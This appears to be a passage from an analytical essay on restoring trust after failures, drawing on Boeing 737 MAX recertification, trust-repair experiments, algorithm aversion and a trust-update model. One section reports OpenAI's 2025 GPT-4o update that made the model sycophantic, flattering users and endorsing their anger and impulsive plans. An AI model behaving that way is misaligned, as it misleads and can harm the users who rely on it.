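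Several groups checked the changes to the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) describes an advisory board with members from NASA, the US Air Force, the Volpe transportation research centre and the FAA, none of whom had worked on the original certification. The board presented its conclusions in the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), and the FAA resolved every finding that the board considered necessary for the aircraft's return. European regulators carried out their own extended design review, summarised in EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). Airline pilots of varying experience from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried the new procedures.

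FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which made the changes compulsory, took effect on 20 November 2020 and works well as a change record. It identifies the rule it replaces, explains the danger, sets out the new requirements and names a manager to contact. The new software has its own part number, so a mechanic can confirm which version an aircraft carries. Before returning to service, each aircraft also needed a test of its angle-of-attack sensors and a flight to at least 20,000 feet with the flaps up.

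The FAA had published a draft in August and received about 230 submissions. Thirty discussed whether two sensors were enough, and many of those wanted a third. Software can usually identify a faulty sensor among three because the other two agree, but with only two it can only detect a disagreement. The FAA replied that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS, so shutting MCAS off when the sensors disagree is acceptable. The shop makes a similar choice when it leaves a claim unpaid because nobody has answered.

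The FAA relied on engineering analysis and on tests in which pilots handled deliberately introduced failures. Trouble-free flights alone could not have shown that the aircraft met the regulations, which allow a combination of failures that would prevent a safe landing only if it is "extremely improbable". Aviation engineers usually take that to mean about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure.

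### What the public could not see

Several commenters, including families of the people who died in Ethiopia, asked the FAA for more of the underlying data. The agency refused to release material that Boeing considered proprietary. It cited a law against disclosing trade secrets, and argued that manufacturers would volunteer less information if they expected it to be published, which would make flying less safe. It had published a technical summary of nearly 100 pages, along with Boeing's instructions to airlines for all but one of the design changes.

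The passenger group FlyersRights.org sued the FAA for the documents behind its decision on the Boeing 737 MAX. The agency had found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them. Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen", and the head of the FAA had also spoken of transparency. In June 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for the FAA. Judge Tatel wrote for the court that general promises of openness fell far short of an explicit commitment to release these documents. A few months earlier, FlyersRights.org (2023), in *FlyersRights.org Files Boeing 737 MAX Freedom of Information Act Lawsuit Reply Brief*, had complained that independent experts still could not judge the aircraft.

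The FAA's argument that manufacturers would volunteer less is plausible, but it is also convenient for an agency whose own decision is under scrutiny. The advisory board was a reasonable compromise because people outside the original certification could examine the fix and publish their conclusions. An operator that promises transparency should list the documents it will release. Otherwise people will expect more than it intends to give, and the promise may later damage trust.

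### What passengers said and did

Polls taken while the MAX was grounded suggested that many people would avoid it. In a survey of 2,000 US passengers reported by the Los Angeles Times (2019), 14% said they would definitely fly on one within six months of its return. Creedy (2019), in *Survey finds 1 in 5 will never be comfortable flying the MAX*, described a Barclays survey of 1,756 travellers in Europe and North America, in which 19% said they would be comfortable flying on it immediately and 21% said they never would be. INFORMS's *When Boeing’s 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (2020) cited Boeing's own surveys, in which more than 40% of potential travellers planned to avoid the aircraft, but predicted that it would fly full.

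Ipsos' *737 MAX Poll* (2020) asked 1,005 US adults on 8 and 9 December 2020, three weeks after the FAA lifted the grounding but before US airlines resumed flights. Only 26% said they were likely to fly on a MAX at that point, and 57% said they were unlikely to. The likely share rose to 37% when respondents were asked to suppose that the aircraft had been back in service for six months. 44% weren't sure how much confidence they had in the MAX. The extensive published evidence had apparently not reached or not persuaded many respondents, and some expected to be more willing to fly after a period of operation without incidents.

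Few passengers seem to have avoided the 737 MAX once flights resumed. United let worried passengers switch to another aircraft for free, and said in TravelGumbo's *Flyers OK with 737 MAX* that "swaps were minimal". American said in Travel Weekly's *United* that it saw no data suggesting that customers didn't want to fly on the MAX. Both airlines had an interest in saying this, and neither gave figures in those articles.

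Even if the airlines were right, a booking is weak evidence of trust. In the Ipsos poll, 64% of people ranked the aircraft's maker or model in the bottom three of nine considerations when buying a ticket. Skift (2021) reported that about half of leisure travellers check the type of aircraft, but mostly to learn its size and amenities. Many passengers may have flown on the MAX without noticing, or because the ticket was cheap.

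Later polls asked about Boeing as a company, so they can't be compared directly with those about the aircraft. According to Morning Consult's *Boeing 737 Max 9 Blowout Blemishes Consumer Trust in the Air Giant*, Boeing had been regaining trust until a door plug blew out of a MAX 9 in January 2024. Its net trust rating then fell from 32 points to 20. The next month, AP-NORC (2024) found that only about 20% of US adults were confident in what aircraft manufacturers did to keep flying safe, and the figures for airlines and federal agencies were similar.

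The door plug had nothing to do with MCAS. Even if all the evidence about sensors and flight-control software were correct, it would be little help in judging how carefully Boeing's factories assembled its aircraft.

### OpenAI's sycophancy reports

OpenAI gave the public much less to check when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

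In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised general steps such as better training techniques and more guardrails. The software developer Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin". OpenAI published a longer one on 2 May, which Willison compared to a good postmortem of a service outage.

That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the likely cause. OpenAI had made several changes, including rewarding the model in training for answers that users rated with a thumbs-up. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results, but no test before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial liked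 it, and later called this the wrong decision.

Outsiders could not have discovered those doubts on their own, so disclosing them makes OpenAI's account more believable. But the promised changes mostly concern decisions inside the company.

| What OpenAI said it would do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Restore the earlier version | Whether ChatGPT became less flattering, by repeating the same questions |
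| Explain known limitations when it announces updates | Whether the release notes contain them |
| Test for sycophancy before release | The published results, if any, and the released model's behaviour |
| Sometimes let volunteers try a model early | Whether OpenAI invites anyone, though "sometimes" makes the promise hard to break |
| Let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when the numbers look good | Almost nothing, because a blocked release leaves no public trace |

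The last promise is the most important because it would have stopped the April update if OpenAI had applied it to the testers' doubts. It is also a kind of escalation rule, triggered by testers' concerns. However, it is incomplete as a change record. OpenAI explained the reason well and described the old practice, but didn't give the new rule's exact wording, effective date, owner or review date. It also didn't say who decides when the testers' concerns conflict with the numbers.

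An outsider could test later models and find them less sycophantic without learning whether this rule was responsible, because better training might have had the same effect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to compare OpenAI's public statements with its actions, but relied on publicly reported information, which would not normally include a release that OpenAI cancelled. OpenAI could make the promise easier to check by publishing each year how many releases it delayed or blocked because of the model's behaviour, and letting an auditor compare that number with its internal records.

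## Which changes persuade people, and why

People can verify that a limit works without learning why the operator adopted it. If an auditor confirms that the shop's payment system blocks large refunds, the owners know the agent can no longer issue them alone. They may still wonder whether the managers cared about the losses or acted only because the owners were furious. The managers' motives matter because no limit covers everything, and someone at the shop will have to deal with the next kind of forgery.

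### What a costly limit reveals

Economists study a similar question with two-player games. Each player decides whether to post a "hostage", usually a deposit of money, which they lose if they later cheat. If the deposit is worth more than the gain from cheating, a player who cheats ends up worse off. Nakayachi and Watabe (2005), in *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*, argued that a deposit can also act as a signal. Offering one unprompted suggests good motives, because a player who planned to cheat would be reluctant to do it. It also suggests ability, since the player must expect to get the deposit back. A player who hands over the same deposit on demand has the same incentive not to cheat but reveals much less about their motives and ability.

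Such a signal is informative only if a careless operator would find it too expensive to copy. Suppose the shop offers to pay a penalty if an outside auditor finds within a year that its refund checks have failed again, and that winning back trust is worth $10,000. A careful shop has a 5% chance of paying the penalty, and a careless one 50%. The careful shop gains from the offer if the penalty is below $200,000 (10,000 ÷ 0.05), but the careless shop gains only if it is below $20,000 (10,000 ÷ 0.5). Only the careful shop would therefore gain from offering a penalty between those figures, whereas a careless competitor could also gain from offering $5,000.

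The $100 refund limit is weaker evidence than a penalty for failure that the shop expects to succeed. A careless shop pays its clerks the same wages as a careful one, and could even save money by telling them to hurry. The limit does show that the shop will spend something to prevent a repeat.

### Volunteering for outside monitoring

Nakayachi and Watabe tested the argument in three experiments. In the first, they analysed answers from 193 Japanese undergraduates, who read a real newspaper article about a well-known instrument maker recalling electric pianos that might give shocks. The students then read that the company had accepted a monitoring committee of academics and consumer representatives. The committee could inspect the factory on demand, the results would be public, and the company would close the factory if the committee caught managers deceiving it. Half the students read that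 the company had volunteered for this, and the rest that it had agreed after the government and consumer groups demanded it.

In both versions the committee inspected the factory repeatedly, found nothing wrong and disbanded. The company then no longer faced the threat of closure if it misbehaved, so a difference in the students' ratings would reflect what they had inferred about its character.

On five-point scales, students rated the company that volunteered 3.81 for motivation (mostly honesty, conscience and care for consumers) and the company that gave in to pressure 2.77. Volunteering also led to a higher rating for ability (3.54 against 2.94), and students thought another incident less likely. The differences in motivation and ability were larger among students who had liked the company beforehand. An operator that volunteers for monitoring may therefore find it easier to win back regular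 customers than critics.

The first experiment couldn't show whether volunteering had raised trust or giving in had lowered it, because students rated the company's trustworthiness only at the end. The second measured trustworthiness before and after the story, and added a group that read nothing about monitoring. Its 307 students read about a fast-food chain that had used chicken from Thailand during the 2004 bird flu outbreak. In every version, the chain stopped buying chicken there. The scores below again run from 1 to 5 (most favourable).

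| Measure | Volunteered for monitoring | Accepted it under pressure | No monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3.35 | 2.65 | 2.48 |
| Change in motivation since before the story | −0.02 | −0.70 | −0.86 |
| Ability | 3.18 | 2.99 | 2.89 |
| Change in ability since before the story | −0.12 | −0.37 | −0.45 |
| Confidence that the chain will avoid future incidents | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.01 |
| Intention to eat there | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.33 |

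Volunteering for monitoring restored perceived motivation almost to its original level. Monitoring under pressure did no better than no monitoring on either motivation or ability; the small differences could easily be chance.

The last row fits the theory less well. Students were just as willing to eat at the chain when outsiders had forced it to accept monitoring as when it had volunteered, and they were less willing when there was no monitoring. Those who read about forced monitoring seem to have been ready to rely on a company whose motives they still doubted. The monitoring results may also have helped, because both monitored groups read that the committee had found no problems, while the third group read no such report. An operator that mainly wants customers to come back may therefore gain as much from a limit that a regulator imposes as from one it volunteers.

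Volunteering also did not make students much more confident about future incidents. Nakayachi and Watabe suggested afterwards that this was because bird flu came from outside the company, which could not fully control it. The shop is in a similar position with forgers. Its customers might accept that it means well and still expect another forgery to get through.

In the third experiment, 43 students each received 500 yen (about $5) and could give any part of it to a partner, who was secretly one of the experimenters. The partner would take the money to another room, where staff would triple it, and could then either return to split everything equally or leave with all the money. The partner left a wallet and mobile phone behind as a hostage. In some sessions he offered to do this, and in others the experimenter told him to.

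In the first round, students passed about the same amount either way, which makes sense because the wallet and phone were worth more than the partner could gain by leaving. The experimenter then claimed to have made a mistake and restarted the game without the hostage. Students whose partner had volunteered now passed more than before, and the others passed less. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant, so the experiment should be repeated with more students.

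All three experiments used students, and the first two relied on written scenarios about companies the students had no dispute with. The scenarios also made clear who had proposed the monitoring, which is often uncertain outside a laboratory. Railway extended its 48-hour deletion window within days of Crane's public demands for changes. Railway may have planned the change anyway, but to an outsider it looks like a concession. The longer window protects customers' data equally well either way.

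Nakayachi and Watabe advised companies to offer monitoring before stakeholders demand it. An operator can invite an outside monitor before it knows what caused an error, so it doesn't have to rush the diagnosis. The shop could invite one on the Monday morning and settle the exact wording of its new rules once it understands how the forgery worked.

They also warned against using the offer as a trick, because a harsh penalty could ruin an organisation that isn't competent enough to avoid it.

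### Giving outsiders the power to stop the system

A monitor who can only publish a report has much less power than the committee in these experiments, whose findings could close a factory. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993), an earlier study, suggests that this power matters. As Nakayachi and Watabe recount, the study asked people about events that might affect their trust in a nuclear power plant. The only event that raised trust substantially was the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down if they thought it unsafe.

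Slovic did not blame conflicts over risk on public ignorance or irrationality. If he was right, a more detailed explanation of the plant's safety systems would not have had the same effect. But people were answering a questionnaire about a hypothetical board, and a real board that never used its authority might have disappointed them.

The shop could give its auditor, or a panel of customers, the power to suspend the refund agent. It would then need enough clerks to process every claim by hand while the agent is off. Otherwise the panel will hesitate to suspend the agent, knowing that thousands of honest customers would wait for their money. The panel also needs to see the results of checked decisions, or it may suspend a reliable agent after one widely shared complaint.

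Strict monitoring imposed by a government has not always reassured people. After Japan found a cow with BSE ("mad cow disease"), its government greatly strengthened checks on beef, so any company trying to ship infected meat risked exposure and ruin. Nakayachi and Watabe point out that consumers still avoided beef for a long time. They take this as a sign that imposed controls don't restore trust, though people may have feared the disease more than they distrusted the producers.

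Retiring a system is usually more expensive, and companies rarely do it. Xiao and colleagues examined 1,060 incidents and found that a product, feature or dataset was permanently or indefinitely withdrawn after 47 of them (4.4%). AI companies accounted for 39 of those cases. FaceApp, for example, dropped a "hot" photo filter after critics said it reinforced racist and Eurocentric standards of beauty. Withdrawal can show that a company no longer considers a harmful system acceptable. It would probably be excessive for the shop, since a rule on reused receipts fixes most of the problem and customers would lose quick refunds if the system were withdrawn.

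### Repentance

An organisation can show that it takes a failure seriously by offering monitoring. In *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression*, Dirks, Kim and colleagues (2011) ran four experiments on two broader kinds of substantive response, penance (such as accepting a punishment) and regulation (rules or policies that guard against a repeat). Both could repair trust, but only to the extent that they persuaded people that the party at fault was repentant. Apologies also worked by persuading people of this.

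*Regaining trust after a transgression* (2011), a press release from the University of Southern California, describes four experiments with participants in the United States and Singapore. Two had participants play a game with a virtual partner, who at one point kept all the money the two had earned together. The other two used a fictional chief executive who asked employees to take a pay cut and then broke a promise to give up share dividends.

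Repentance here means that the offender regrets the act and is resolved to behave differently. In some cases, a convincing apology alone restored more trust than preventive measures or even offers of money. Regulation was effective when combined with a believable apology. Kim, one of the researchers, gave the example of Anthony Weiner, a US congressman who resigned over a sexting scandal. Kim thought the resignation would not restore any trust because Weiner had so clearly been forced into it, whereas a voluntary resignation could have shown repentance.

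An apology can also reduce trust, because it admits responsibility. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* (Brühl, Basel and Kury, 2018) reports an experiment with 368 people that compared an apology with an excuse and a refusal to explain. The apology raised trust by being more credible, but lowered it by making the organisation look more responsible. Adding a change that takes money or effort might make the apology credible enough for the gain to outweigh the loss, but this is a guess, because the experiment didn't include such a change.

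In the second experiment by Dirks and colleagues, people gave more weight to signs of repentance after a lapse of competence than after a lapse of integrity. This favours Bachmann and colleagues' view that rules alone would do less after dishonesty over Gillespie and Dietz's proposal that constraints would work better there. It doesn't settle the disagreement over when formal controls work best, because a rule can also reassure people by making a repeat harder, whether or not they think anyone is sorry.

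An AI agent can write an apology, but its operator has to make amends and set the new rules. If the shop announces a $100 limit without admitting fault, customers may take it for a routine change or a way to save money at their expense. The announcement would be more convincing if a manager admitted that the shop had set the original $500 limit without any check for reused receipts. The manager could also offer something that costs the shop money, such as compensation for late refunds.

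### When the rule gets the credit

Some researchers doubt that formal rules restore trust. Earlier research had shown that organisations often turn to rules and contracts when trust is missing, with poor results. Sitkin and Roth (1993), in *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic “Remedies” for Trust/Distrust*, explained this by distinguishing doubts about whether someone can do a particular task reliably from doubts about whether that person shares one's values. They argued that formal rules address only doubts about reliability, and illustrated the theory with organisations' responses to employees with HIV/AIDS.

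This is less discouraging for the shop because the agent failed at a task, and a rule on reused receipts makes the shop more reliable at that task. But some customers may conclude that the shop uses an agent because it cares more about cutting wages than about treating people properly, and a lower refund limit won't change their minds.

Mayer and colleagues also worried that people would credit the controls for any good behaviour that followed. *Doing Away with Lawyers* (Magee, 2003) describes an experiment on this that Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan published in 2002. One player could keep $8 or give it to a second player, which tripled it to $24. The second player could then split the money equally or keep $20 and return $4. The game lasted four rounds. Some participants learned that the second player had chosen a binding contract for the first two rounds and then rejected it. The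 others played without contracts throughout.

With the contract in place, the first players trusted their partner 100% of the time. Once the contract was gone, that fell to about 40%. Those who never had a contract trusted their partner about 86% of the time at the start and showed no such fall. Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that the contract had kept people from seeing cooperation as a sign of trustworthiness. They suggested non-binding agreements, such as verbal promises, which set expectations but leave people free to show good faith.

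At least part of the fall could have a simpler explanation, which is that a partner who suddenly rejects a contract looks like someone preparing to cheat. Nakayachi and Watabe's third experiment avoids this problem because the hostage disappeared through a supposed mistake by the experimenter. Students whose partner had posted it on demand still became less trusting, which suggests that people discount good behaviour when it is compelled. However, only 43 students took part.

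Keeping the shop's payment block would be better than replacing it with non-binding promises, because the agent has already made errors when nothing stopped it and the owners' money is at stake. The shop could still learn about the agent in other ways. For instance, the agent could record what it would have decided on each claim above $100, and the shop could compare those decisions with the results of a careful check.

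Contracts don't always crowd out trust, either. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* reports a study by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger that found roughly the opposite. One way to reconcile the findings is that a contract can coordinate people as well as restrain them. An escalation rule both stops the agent from paying a $240 claim and lets the customer learn who will decide and by when. If the clerk then answers on time, the customer has some evidence that the shop keeps its word.

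An operator with a good record might also earn trust without volunteering for monitoring. In related questionnaire experiments with 561 Japanese undergraduates, satisfactory management without any monitoring raised perceived integrity and competence almost as much as voluntary monitoring did. Imposed monitoring raised neither.

But those students simply learned that the management had been satisfactory. The shop needs months of checked decisions to show this, and customers who have left won't see them. Nakayachi and Watabe thought the main practical advantage of a voluntary offer was that the company can choose when to make it and can do so before any customers have come back.

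### Experiments with AI systems

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have changed an escalation rule after an AI error and then measured trust. The closest, *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), tested what people do when they learn that an AI has been updated.

The study's 300 participants classified pictures of shapes or animals with help from a simulated AI. Some pictures were easy, such as a horse, and others showed animals that few people could name, such as a markhor. The AI was accurate in the first phase, made many mistakes in the second and was accurate again in the third. Participants got no feedback, but they could spot the AI's mistakes on the easy pictures, and then trusted it less on the hard ones too.

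Before the third phase, each participant received an apology, a denial, a promise to do better, a notice that the model had been updated, or no message. The update notice worked best, raising trust above its original level. The apology came second, and the denial did worst. Participants who received no message regained only part of their lost trust when the system became accurate again.

The signalling argument doesn't easily explain this result, because the notice required no sacrifice and any operator could copy it. Like the visible corrections in Sun and Cryder's study, the notice may have worked by suggesting that the cause of the mistakes was gone. After a competence failure, people may care more about that than about the operator's motives.

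It also shows how easily an operator can raise trust too far. Nobody had updated the AI, and it behaved the same way whichever message people saw. It was accurate in both the first and third phases, so there seems to be little reason to trust it more at the end than at the beginning. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting an AI after updates that made it worse.

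Users of real agents may have even less chance to judge an update for themselves. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users how agents mishandle delegated work. The failures users considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. The paper also cites Pochampally and colleagues, who found that users often regretted delegating when an agent exceeded the authority they meant to give it, even if they rated the result a success. People may therefore care whether an agent stays within its decision boundaries even when crossing them would cause no loss.

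Other recent experiments vary only the words that follow a failure. Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, showed 586 people in the United States a news story about a fictitious airline's chatbot. The airline replied by blaming customers for misusing the chatbot, with or without an expression of empathy. The airline's reputation averaged about 4.3 out of 7 with empathy. Without it, the score was 3.96 or 3.46, depending on whom the story blamed. The airline didn't offer to change the chatbot in either reply, so the study can't show whether fixing it would have helped more than expressing empathy.

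*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested a robot's apology after a scripted failure in construction-style tasks. Because people became less willing to give the robot work after as few as two errors, the researchers recommended, but did not test, an escalation rule in which errors automatically trigger a request for human confirmation or a switch to a safer fallback.

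*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) studies the reverse case, in which an AI checks a human adviser who makes mistakes. The experiment compares no checking with proactive and reactive checks, and measures trust separately in the adviser, the AI and the two as a team. The researchers expected a visible check to shift some of the credit from the adviser to the AI or the team. If that also happens when people check an AI, the shop's customers will rightly come to trust its clerks or its refund process more, and the agent no more than before.

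The older findings apply best to trust in the operator. Using an AI agent doesn't change who volunteers for monitoring or who accepts the penalty, so people can draw the same conclusions about the shop's managers as they did about a piano maker. Also, like most AI errors, the failures in Nakayachi and Watabe's first two experiments (a bad electrical connection and a supply of risky chicken) look more like lapses of competence than of honesty.

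The findings from those experiments apply less well to an ordinary change in an agent's limits. The companies in the experiments risked closure, whereas an operator that lowers a refund limit risks very little. People also learn little about an operator's motives when it takes a step the law already requires. None of this research shows that people can tell a useful limit from a useless one, because the scenarios reported clean inspections whether or not the company had volunteered.

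A better experiment would vary the change and the agent's reliability separately. Participants would make refund claims at a simulated shop and watch its agent make a serious error. They would then learn that the shop had volunteered a lower limit, accepted one under pressure, sent an update notice or changed nothing. Half of each group would next deal with an agent that had improved, and half with one that had not. If the voluntary limit raised trust in the agent equally in both halves, its persuasive effect would not depend on how well the agent works.

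## How trust moves after the error and the change

Most of the experiments described so far measured trust only once or twice, soon after the error. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this a "snapshot" view and point out that two people can report the same trust at the same moment while their trust is moving in different directions. If a December survey finds the shop's customers lukewarm about its refund process, their trust could be recovering or still falling.

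### How quickly people drop a machine

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, with 2,367 participants in total, on what people do after seeing an algorithm make mistakes. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and forecast how well past applicants later did. A statistical model made the same forecasts. First, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results, some saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the results, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

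People's errors in this task were 15% to 29% larger than the model's, so the model was the better choice. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Their confidence ratings, on a five-point scale, help explain this choice.

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
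| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Participants who saw the model's results rated their confidence in it about half a point lower. Those who saw their own errors, which were larger, stayed about as confident in themselves as everyone else. In a study where people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, seeing the model's results also made them less likely to choose the model, although seeing the stranger's errors lowered confidence in the stranger too. The effect on choices appeared again in two studies where participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers and made errors nearly twice as large as the model's. In the smaller study, however, the effect among people who had seen the model perform better could have been due to chance.

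These errors were minor. The model's ranking was off by a few places, as any forecast can be. An agent can therefore lose people's confidence through errors that its operator wouldn't call an incident.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Participants had to use the model for every official forecast or for none. The finding is encouraging for an operator that gives people an override, but an override too small to correct a serious error may make people just as willing to use the system.

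Other research suggests that people aren't always harsher on machines. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites work by Berger and colleagues in which bad advice reduced people's reliance on an algorithm no more than on a person, provided the algorithm could learn. It also cites Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, who found that people reacted less negatively to a brand scandal when an algorithm, rather than a person, had caused the harm. The shop's customers might therefore give up on the agent quickly but still judge the shop fairly leniently.

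Trust also depends on the kind of mistake. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a study in which people assumed that whatever is hard for a human is hard for an AI. When an AI failed at something humans find easy, people inferred too much about its other abilities. A clerk at the shop would probably have recognised the forged receipt by the third or fourth claim, so customers may conclude that an agent that missed it 60 times is hopeless at everything, even though it might apply the returns policy very well.

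### Blame for other systems

An error can also damage trust in systems that had nothing to do with it. Longoni and colleagues ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about government benefits. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly care fell from 56 hours to 32 after a recalculation. Half read that an algorithm had done the recalculation, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The likelihood of error was rated 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

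The gap was about the same among participants who worked or had trained in computing (5.30 against 4.78), and in another study scores on a test of AI knowledge made no difference. The gap depended on people seeing algorithms as much alike. When the researchers told participants that states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common, it almost disappeared (4.64 against 4.45).

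If a separate agent answers the shop's delivery questions, the shop could therefore tell customers that the agent is a different system. But it should say this only if the difference is real. If both agents run on the same language model, customers have some reason to worry about both.

One of the 13 studies comes close to testing an escalation rule. Its 304 participants read that Michigan had miscalculated most of its disability benefits, then rated how likely Ohio was to miscalculate its own.

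| Who erred in Michigan | Who would decide in Ohio | Likelihood of error in Ohio (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm | Another algorithm | 5.39 |
| A person | Another person | 4.60 |
| An algorithm | A person, with an algorithm's help | 4.30 |

Giving a person the final decision removed the spillover entirely. But participants didn't know how well that person would check the algorithm's work, so d in the threshold formula could have been 0.8 or 0.1. A reviewer who approves everything could have reassured them just as much. Participants were also given a flattering description of the algorithm, as something that would "enhance and augment" human intelligence. Ohio's system had not failed, so the study can't show whether adding a reviewer restores trust in the system that failed.

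Spillover can change what people plan to do. In a study of parents and pregnant women, participants who read about an algorithm's failure said they would be less likely to apply for family assistance than those who read about a person's failure (3.97 versus 2.93, on a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply). By the same logic, the shop could lose customers because a competitor's refund agent failed.

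### Trust as a running estimate

Some researchers model recovery by treating trust as an estimate that people revise after each experience with a system. Lee and Moray proposed an early version in 1992. According to Guo and Yang, the 1992 model calculated trust at each moment from the previous level of trust, performance on the task and whether the automation had failed.

Guo and Yang's own model keeps two totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Predicted trust is

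α ÷ (α + β),

which always lies between 0 and 1. Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight to β. The full model treats trust as a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value between 0 and 1 is, and this fraction is the curve's average.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a customer starts with α = 20 and β = 2, and that a success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 10.

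| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 20 | 2 | 0.91 |
| After one failure | 20 | 12 | 0.63 |
| After 28 successes | 48 | 12 | 0.80 |
| After 100 successes | 120 | 12 | 0.91 |
| After a second failure | 120 | 22 | 0.85 |

Recovery is quick at first and then slows. The first 28 successes undo more than half of the damage, and the rest takes another 72. The second failure reduces trust by much less than the first because the customer now has a longer record to weigh against it. Getting back to 0.91 would still take 100 more successes.

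Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' automatic threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of Lee and Moray's model was off by about 0.10, though Guo and Yang had removed some of its inputs to make the comparison fair. For most participants, failures did affect trust more than successes.

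The model fitted some people badly. A group that Guo and Yang call "oscillators" kept swinging between high and low trust, and four "disbelievers" reported very low trust through almost all of the 100 trials. The experiment took about an hour, and the only money participants had at stake was a bonus of up to $5, so it shows little about how people recover from a serious loss.

In the long run, the model predicts that trust settles at a level that depends on the system's reliability r, the weight of a success s and the weight of a failure f:

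r × s ÷ (r × s + (1 − r) × f).

With the invented weights, trust settles at 0.91 for an agent that is right 99% of the time and at 0.66 for one that is right 95% of the time. The lower figure isn't necessarily too low, because if one false refund costs the shop as much as ten correct ones are worth, it makes sense to weigh failures ten times as heavily. But the weights describe how people react to failures, and people may react far more or less strongly than the cost justifies.

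### What a rule change does to the estimate

In Guo and Yang's model, a system's ability is assumed to stay the same, but an operator changes a system's rules to make it more reliable. Suppose a clerk at the shop has followed 1,000 decisions by a process that is right 95% of the time. The clerk's trust is then about 0.66. The shop fixes the main cause of error, which makes the process right 99% of the time. After another 1,000 decisions, the clerk's trust rises only to about 0.77, because the old failures still count in full. If the clerk had believed in the fix and started a new estimate, trust would have reached 0.91.

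A truthful announcement can therefore help people reach calibrated trust sooner, because it gives them a reason to discount the old record. A false announcement gives anyone who believes it the same reason, as with the update notice in the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, where the system had not been updated. The difference is whether checked decisions made after the change support the announcement.

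The model also assumes that people see the agent's successes, but most of the shop's stakeholders see very few. A customer who claims four refunds a year would need 25 years to see 100 correct ones. The clerks mostly see claims that the agent may not settle alone, and hardly any of the ones it gets right. The shop has to publish the agent's record if it wants people's trust to reflect it.

### Apologies that wear out

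Guo and Yang's model does not represent apologies, which are neither successes nor failures. Researchers who study robots have tested apologies and other verbal responses in detail, mostly after a single mistake. *Three strikes and you are out!*, by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, tested them after three mistakes. According to Innovation Toronto, 240 participants worked with a robot co-worker, and the experiment compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises as responses to its mistakes.

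*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that after a robot made three mistakes, neither apologies, explanations, promises nor denials had fully repaired people's view of its ability or integrity. Denials were consistently the least effective, while the other three ended up working about equally well.

Part of the reason may be that the mistakes came too close together. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) suggest that trust may not have had time to recover between them. The running estimate below shows trust after each failure, using the same invented weights as before, and gives an idea of how much the spacing could matter.

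| | Three failures in a row | 100 successes between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first failure | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| After the first | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| After the second | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| After the third | 0.38 | 0.87 |

On this account, the apologies failed because people had seen three mistakes and few successes, not because they had heard the apologies before. The experiment can't rule out this explanation. Ruling it out would require an experiment that varied the gap between mistakes.

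But the model probably understates the harm of a repeated error after a fix, because it gives every failure the same weight. A second forged receipt that got past the shop's new check would be both another failure and evidence that the shop had not fixed what it said it had. A company has the same problem if it recalls its driverless cars' software and then the failure happens again.

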